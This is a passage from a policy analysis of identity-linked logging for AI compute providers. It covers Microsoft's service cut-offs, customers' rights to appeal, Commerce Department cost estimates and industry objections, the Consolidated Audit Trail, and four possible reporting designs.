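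A search of business records will also miss any misuse that local staff know about but leave out of their messages. The Israeli newspaper *Globes* reported that Microsoft had investigated whether its Israeli branch was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. The Decoder reports that Microsoft has since announced an anonymous channel for reporting concerns and stricter reviews before it signs contracts with security agencies.

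Microsoft disabled only particular subscriptions and continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The unit had more than three weeks' public warning. The *Guardian*'s intelligence sources said it planned to move the data to Amazon's cloud, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the newspaper's request for comment. JNS, citing *Globes*, reports that some Israeli defence systems had moved to Amazon and Google by May 2026. Microsoft ended its own part in the activity and probably caused some disruption, but there is no sign that the activity stopped.

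The restrictions may also have made evidence harder to authenticate. The Yeshiva World's *EVIDENCE AT RISK* relays a claim that they are complicating an American prosecution of a man accused of taking part in the 7 October 2023 attack on Israel. He has asked the court to halt the authentication of six recordings. The claim is second-hand and should carry little weight, but the risk is plausible because courts need to know where a recording came from, which is harder to show once the original storage is inaccessible.

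### Microsoft and Nayara Energy

Two months earlier, Microsoft had suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, soon after the European Union imposed sanctions on it on 18 July 2025. The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 per cent of Nayara, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025). Nayara's employees lost access to their email and company data, but Microsoft restored service within days.

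Nayara sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court, complaining that the company was withholding Nayara's own data, as well as software Nayara had fully paid for, according to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025). Outlook Business' *Microsoft suspends Nayara's digital tool access after EU sanctions* reported that Nayara also argued Microsoft had acted without notice or consultation and without any basis in Indian or American law.

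The court issued notice on the petition on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services before the hearing, and the court disposed of the case (The Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). Microsoft said it was still discussing continuity of service with the European Union.

Microsoft didn't need usage records to decide to suspend Nayara, because the company's name was on a public list. The suspension was legally difficult because Nayara was an Indian company buying from Microsoft's Indian subsidiary. In a statement quoted by S&P Global, Nayara described the suspension as Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of European sanctions. No judge decided whether that interpretation was correct, because Microsoft ended the suspension before the hearing. Compute providers would face the same problem whenever one country ordered them to cut off a customer and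 another country's courts protected that customer.

The harm to Nayara is difficult to measure. Outlook Business reported that internal communications collapsed immediately. Nayara turned to an Indian company, Rediff, for email, but said after the restoration that there had been no disruption to business continuity. It had reason to stress the damage when suing for an injunction and to play it down when reassuring customers. The refinery reduced its output, but Hydrocarbon Processing attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts.

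Neither Microsoft case involved a large AI training run. They provide evidence about how a provider decides to withdraw access and what the customer does next, but little about how hard it is to halt thousands of chips.

### Wrongful cut-offs and the right to appeal

Providers will sometimes cut off the wrong customer. They may confuse two companies with similar names, or blame a customer for what a thief did with its key. In the earlier example, about one in five of the classifier's alarms was still false after screening by size, so closing accounts automatically would cut off innocent customers. An alarm is a good reason to telephone the customer and perhaps to pause a job, but not to delete anything.

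At an illustrative $3 per chip-hour, a ten-day hold on Larkfield's 1,024 chips would waste about $740,000 of computing, not counting any delay to its product. A provider that always bears this cost will hesitate to act on good evidence, but one that never bears it has little reason to be careful. It might be fair for the provider to refund the rental after a mistaken hold and owe further damages only if it ignored its own procedure.

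A customer's own users can suffer more than the customer does. If a hospital relies on Larkfield's finished model to sort scans, closing Larkfield's account interrupts the hospital's work even though the hospital has broken no rule. Nayara had about 6,600 fuel stations and, by S&P Global's figures, about 8 per cent of India's refining capacity, so a long suspension could have affected many people who had no part in the dispute. Providers can limit this harm by stopping training at once and giving users of existing services time to move, unless those services are themselves the danger.

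The 2024 proposal gave customers who lost access few rights. A person facing a penalty could have petitioned within 30 days, and the Secretary would have had another 30 days to decide, but the section on special measures gave customers who lost their accounts no similar appeal. Providers would have had to plan some form of "redress" for customers whom they could not verify or whose information might have been compromised, but each provider would have designed its own. A foreign customer might still have sued, but the case would probably have taken longer than its training run.

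The US constitutional guarantee of due process, like the Fourth Amendment, binds only the government. A customer with constitutional rights can therefore demand a fair procedure if the Commerce Department orders the cut-off, but must rely mainly on its contract if the provider acts on its own. Officials who wanted to avoid appeals could be tempted to suggest a cut-off informally instead of ordering it, so a compute law should require them to put such suggestions in writing.

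Given the figures for delay, the timing of the hearing should probably depend on what the customer could do in the meantime. For a customer with 10,000 H100s at the start of a 90-day run, a week's hearing before any cut-off would let through about 8 per cent of the work. That is a modest amount to accept to avoid a serious mistake, and cutting the customer's quota during the week would reduce it further. In the final week the same hearing would let the customer finish, so the provider should pause the job first and hear the appeal immediately afterwards. An attack leaves no time for a hearing before the cut-off.

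The person who hears the appeal should not be the one who ordered the suspension, and should be able to see the evidence even if the customer can see only a summary. The suspension should also end automatically after a fixed period unless the reviewer renews it. Otherwise a provider or regulator could win by not responding, since a start-up without compute may run out of money before anyone reaches a decision.

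## Costs to providers, and how the design choices compare

Compute providers would pay most of the cost of identity-linked logging at first and presumably pass it on to customers. Nobody knows the amount precisely. The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that its 2024 proposed rule would cost American companies between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year.

### The Commerce Department's estimate

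The range is so wide mainly because Commerce did not know how many companies the rule would cover. The low estimate is based on 25 companies and the high one on 1,837. That works out to roughly $11,000 to $93,000 per company per year.

The breakdown below spreads one-off costs over ten years at a 7 per cent discount rate, which makes the low total slightly higher.

| Task | Low estimate | High estimate |
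|---|---|---|
| Learning about the rule | $3,004 | $0.4 million |
| Writing an identification programme | $25,122 | $2.3 million |
| Checking customers | $77,880 | $71.5 million |
| Updating the programme | $97,440 | $72.8 million |
| Annual certifications | $34,580 | $6.6 million |
| Teaching foreign resellers the rules | $13,082 | $2.9 million |
| Processing reports on foreign customers and resellers | $25,525 | $15.2 million |
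| **Total** | **$276,633** | **$171.7 million** |

Commerce's cost estimate covers only the hours worked by operations managers and lawyers. It leaves out software, outside firms that verify documents, and record storage. Commerce assumed that each provider would open 100 to 1,000 accounts a year that needed checking, and that a manager would spend 20 minutes on each. At $118 an hour, which is double the average wage to allow for benefits and overheads, each check costs $39.

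The Commerce Department's estimate of the government's own costs seems to contain an error. The department expected 500 notifications a year, each requiring two officials to spend ten hours apiece at $102.30 an hour. That comes to $1,023,000, but the published figure is $409,200, which matches four hours apiece. Either sum would pay for little more than reading documents. The department also acknowledged that it lacked the data to put a monetary value on the rule's benefits.

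### Identity checks

Commerce received nearly 500 comments on the proposal (Friedman, *BSA's Commerce Comments Address Reducing Costs for IaaS Providers*). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized internet companies, objected strongly to the $39 figure. It cited a 2022 survey of global banks by Fenergo, a compliance software vendor, in which a single KYC review cost $500 to $4,500 and took 31 to 210 days.

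Each figure could be right for a different kind of customer. Software can probably check a hobbyist's passport and payment card in well under 20 minutes. Tracing Larkfield's ownership through its Singapore parent would take much longer, and the bank figure is a better guide to the cost of that work. A $4,500 review would add only 0.1 per cent to Larkfield's rental of about $4.4 million. The same review of a customer who pays $10 a month to host a website would cost more than the provider receives from that customer in 37 years.

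Setting up the checks is a separate cost. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering and more than $1 million, because existing sign-up systems take payments and cannot examine identity documents. Commerce estimated that developing a programme would take 80 hours of a manager's time, or $9,440. The $1 million estimate comes from an interested party and the coalition gave no breakdown, but 80 hours is hardly credible for a company that has to rebuild its sign-up process.

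The coalition also pointed out that providers rarely, if ever, ask who owns a business customer. Resellers have a commercial reason to resist sharing their customers' names with a supplier, which could then approach those customers directly.

### Storage, staff and legal risk

Storing the logs costs very little. If a provider recorded the nine measurements that Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses, once a second, on all 1,024 of Larkfield's chips for 60 days, it would collect about 48 billion readings. At four bytes each, they would fill 191 gigabytes, and storing them for two years would cost $92 at an illustrative $0.02 per gigabyte per month. Backups and time stamps might multiply this several times, but the expense would still be small.

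Staff cost far more. In the earlier false-alarm example, screening by size left the provider with about 26 alarms a month. If each took four hours to resolve at Commerce's rate of $118 an hour, they would cost about $12,000 a month. Without the screening, there would be about 325 alarms, costing about $153,000 a month. Keeping one person on duty day and night to cut off attacks takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs just over $1 million at the same rate. Large providers already employ such people for their own security, but a small provider may have nobody on duty overnight.

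Large companies worried about the legal risks too. CCIA, a trade body whose members include major cloud providers, warned in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the identity rules would conflict with privacy laws in sixteen American states and with the European requirement to collect no more personal data than necessary. Commerce thought its proposal avoided these conflicts because the privacy laws either did not protect the information or allowed exceptions for it.

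CCIA also doubted that Commerce had the authority to issue the rule. The emergency-powers law behind it does not cover purely American transactions, yet a provider would have to check its American customers to find the foreign ones. If a court agreed with CCIA, providers would have spent money on identity checks that no valid rule required. Providers with abuse-prevention programmes could be exempted, but Commerce could revoke the exemption without notice or appeal, so CCIA expected many companies to choose identity checks they considered useless rather than rely on it.

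### Why small providers pay more

Suppose, for illustration, that an identification programme costs $1 million regardless of how many customers a provider has. A provider with 50,000 customers pays $20 per customer, while one with 200 pays $5,000. Adding a $39 check for each customer raises these figures to $59 and $5,039, so the fixed cost still accounts for nearly all of what the small provider pays.

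The burden on a provider depends on how much its customers spend. If each of the 200 customers rents $500,000 of GPU time a year, the programme's cost of $5,000 per customer is 1 per cent of revenue. If each pays $1,000 a year for web hosting, the programme costs five times the provider's revenue. Small companies that rent chips to AI developers can therefore bear the cost much more easily than small web hosts.

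The Commerce Department considered exempting small providers but decided against it, because attackers could do serious damage from a small provider's machines. This makes sense for hackers, who would otherwise choose an exempt provider. The reasoning is weaker for AI training, because a company with 100 GPUs cannot host a large training run. A rule aimed at such runs could exempt providers with too little hardware to host one.

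A high compute threshold would limit the duty to even fewer customers. The provider in the sampling example had 4,000 customers, 20 of whom rented most of the chips. Investigating those 20 at $4,500 each would cost $90,000, compared with $156,000 for a 20-minute check of all 4,000 and $18 million for a full investigation of all of them. The provider's staff could also investigate 20 companies by hand, without rebuilding the sign-up page, so the provider would avoid much of the $1 million.

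The saving depends on each provider being able to tell which customers are large. If large customers split their orders among providers, the providers have to pool their counts, and no published estimate covers the cost of pooling.

### What the critics thought the checks would achieve

Many commenters also doubted that the checks would work. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition relied on a September 2023 report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The committee concluded that identity checks were "unlikely to decrease" foreign hackers' abuse of American infrastructure and would increase demand for stolen identities. But it also said that nobody had briefed it on any rigorous study of the tradeoffs, so its forecast had no better data behind it than the Commerce Department's.

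CCIA gave the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that used hijacked routers to hide its attacks. Hackers who can do that have little need to rent a server. This objection is much weaker for AI training, because a developer who wants 10,000 H100s for 90 days can't get that computing power from hijacked routers.

Civil-liberties objections also focused on ordinary users. The Consumer Choice Center, a consumer group, warned in *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* (2024) that the rule threatened online free speech. The Global Network Initiative, a human-rights coalition, raised concerns about collecting information on users in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024). The Internet Infrastructure Coalition worried about people under repressive governments who use virtual private networks (VPNs) to hide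 their internet traffic. If Commerce counted VPNs as infrastructure, a provider might have to turn away a dissident whose identity it could not verify. CCIA added that providers would stop offering some free security services to small businesses and charities, and that other governments might copy the rule to find journalists.

A rule limited to very large rentals would avoid most of these harms, since dissidents don't rent 1,000 GPUs. But it would not address the complaint in CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024) that reports on large AI models would undermine trust in American providers.

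Several critics preferred exempting companies that run abuse-prevention programmes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) asked Commerce to specify the minimum contents of such a programme and give companies due process before revoking an exemption. Identity checks had broader support in the 2021 consultation. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded that commenters generally favoured verifying all prospective customers, although most expected substantial costs.

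### Whether customers and providers move

Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* reports that commenters also feared honest AI developers would move to foreign providers. The 2024 proposal applied to American providers, so a customer could easily have avoided the questions by renting the same kind of chip from a French company. The rule never took effect, so this prediction is untested.

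Export controls provide some evidence that large customers will cross borders for computing. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* reports that Chinese companies' demand for rented chips helped drive South-East Asia's data-centre boom. However, these companies were avoiding a ban, which is a much stronger reason to move than a request for ownership documents.

The remote access rule is harder to avoid by changing provider, because it applies wherever the chips are. It may even send business to American companies. According to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*, local operators in Singapore face strict licensing, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google receive exemptions.

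For operators in the region, delay may cost more than the checks. Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, told CNA he expected new projects with Chinese links to be delayed by months, and lenders to wait until they knew when the chips would arrive. Some Malaysian deals were already on hold before the rule came out. These reactions are from the first days after the announcement, when it was too early for figures on customers or providers that had moved.

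The presidential advisory committee also predicted friction with allies, but governments in the region have been fairly accommodating in public. Singapore described itself as a "trusted international business hub" (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, 2026) and asked Washington about access for its own companies. Its prime minister said Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls but offered to facilitate American checks (HeadTopics, *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*). Malaysia told its data centres to comply with the US chip rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

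Both countries need American chips and may be keeping stronger objections private. Israel has a separate grievance over the rule's chip design provisions. Holland & Knight point out that Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot qualify for "authorized" status, so those without existing approval face immediate disruption.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

American stock markets already have a central log like those described in some compute proposals. The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) collects records of securities trades and links them to customers. Exchanges operate it under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

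InvestmentNews' *SEC moves to cut costs for Consolidated Audit Trail after court setback* reports that the audit trail's projected costs had passed $248 million, and that new savings would lower the 2025 forecast to roughly $196 million. The SEC's chairman complained that operating costs had "ballooned beyond belief". MLex's *US SEC says it cut up to $94.1 million* (2026) reports that the SEC announced cuts of up to that amount to the 2025 budget in March 2026. If the SEC was counting from the $248 million, about $154 million would remain.

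Even the $196 million exceeds Commerce's highest estimate for the whole 2024 proposal. A compute log could be much cheaper, because renting machines produces few events. Larkfield's job needed one command to start the servers and one to stop them. The cost would depend largely on how much telemetry the regulator wanted. Nine readings a second from each of a million GPUs would produce 778 billion readings a day, while one usage total per GPU per hour would produce 24 million.

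Litigation over who should pay for the CAT has gone on for years. In 2023 the SEC approved a plan that let exchanges pass all their CAT costs to brokers while keeping control of the system (National Law Review's *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?* (2025)). The Eleventh Circuit struck down the plan on 25 July 2025 but left the database running (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC's 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025)). The SEC then adopted a two-year arrangement that splits the CAT cost of each trade equally between the exchange and the two brokers (FindKnowDo's *SEC Adopts Two-Year Interim CAT Funding Model*).

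The dispute continued in February 2026, when the SEC declined to act immediately to stop the operators from spending money they had collected under the old plan (Corso, 2026, *SEC Rejects Call To Halt Consolidated Audit Trail Spending*). By May the original challengers had returned to the Eleventh Circuit with a new petition. SIFMA, a securities trade association, supported it in a *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

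Another lawsuit, *Davidson v. SEC*, challenges the database itself. NCLA, the civil-liberties group behind the suit, describes the CAT in *CAT's Out of Cash* as mass surveillance that violates the Fourth Amendment. Separately, according to Sidley, the SEC's chairman has called for a review that includes how much data the CAT should collect.

A compute regulator could easily repeat the funding mistake. If officials choose what a log must contain and providers pay for all of it, the officials have little reason to keep costs down. Congress could reduce the problem by specifying in the statute what logs must contain and how they are funded, and by paying part of the cost from the regulator's budget.

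### Four designs

The cost of a scheme depends heavily on where the records go.

| Design | What it can detect | What it exposes | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept and produced on demand | The customer behind a known incident | One customer's file at a time | The provider, mainly for storage and retrieval |
| Periodic reports above a threshold | Large customers, weeks or months late | Large customers' names and usage | Providers with large customers |
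| Live feed to the regulator | Large runs in progress, including some split between providers | Every covered customer's usage, in one place | Providers and the regulator, both heavily |
| Independent auditor who reports only findings | Missing customers, weak checks and altered logs | Everything to the auditor, little to the government | The provider, through audit fees |

Having providers hand over records only on request suits investigations of attacks, where the police start with an IP address and a time and need the provider to identify the customer. Because storage is cheap, even a small provider could afford this part of the scheme, and the government would hold no data on customers it had no reason to investigate. The provider could also challenge a request before complying. But investigators have to know which records to request. A secret training run may harm nobody while it is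 under way, in which case no victim would report it and investigators would have no report to prompt a request.

A regulator that mainly wants to know who is training large models could get most of the answer from periodic reports. Few customers would cross a high threshold, and providers could afford to investigate them properly. However, reports can miss a run that spans two periods. Suppose providers report any customer who exceeds 2 × 10²⁴ operations in a quarter. Larkfield's run of 2.1 × 10²⁴ lasts from 3 March to 2 May, so about 1.0 × 10²⁴ falls in the first quarter and 1.1 × 10²⁴ in the second, and the run appears in neither report. A running total over the previous 90 days would catch it, though possibly only as it finished. Malaysia plans to make its data centres declare their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips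 Abroad* (2026). This cruder kind of disclosure would help to count the hardware but would not identify the customers.

Only a live feed could let a regulator add up one customer's use across several providers on the same day and intervene before a run finished. A customer with 10,000 H100s completes a third of a 90-day run in 30 days, so a monthly report could come too late. The speed is worth paying for only if officials are on duty to respond. The feed would also be the most valuable target for thieves, and if it included named engineers' sign-ins, it would probably face the strongest constitutional challenge. Limiting the feed to hourly chip counts for large customers, listed under coded names, would reduce both problems and avoid most of the cost.

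An auditor is the best protection against a dishonest provider. The other three designs depend on records the provider supplies, whereas an auditor can count the chips and find the 500 GPUs the records leave out. She can also read trade secrets without passing them to the government, which might make inspection acceptable in countries that would refuse to hand customer records to American officials. If two auditors spent six weeks on a provider at $157 an hour, Commerce's rate for lawyers, the visit would cost about $75,000. That is $1.50 per customer for the provider with 50,000 customers and $377 for the one with 200. The main weaknesses are that the auditor may arrive months after a run ends, and that a regulator who receives only her findings cannot combine one provider's records with another's.

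For AI training, the best value probably comes from having every provider keep records, requiring reports above a high threshold, and auditing the few providers with enough chips for a large run. A live feed would be easier to justify if customers often split large runs between providers, but nobody has published data on how often they do.
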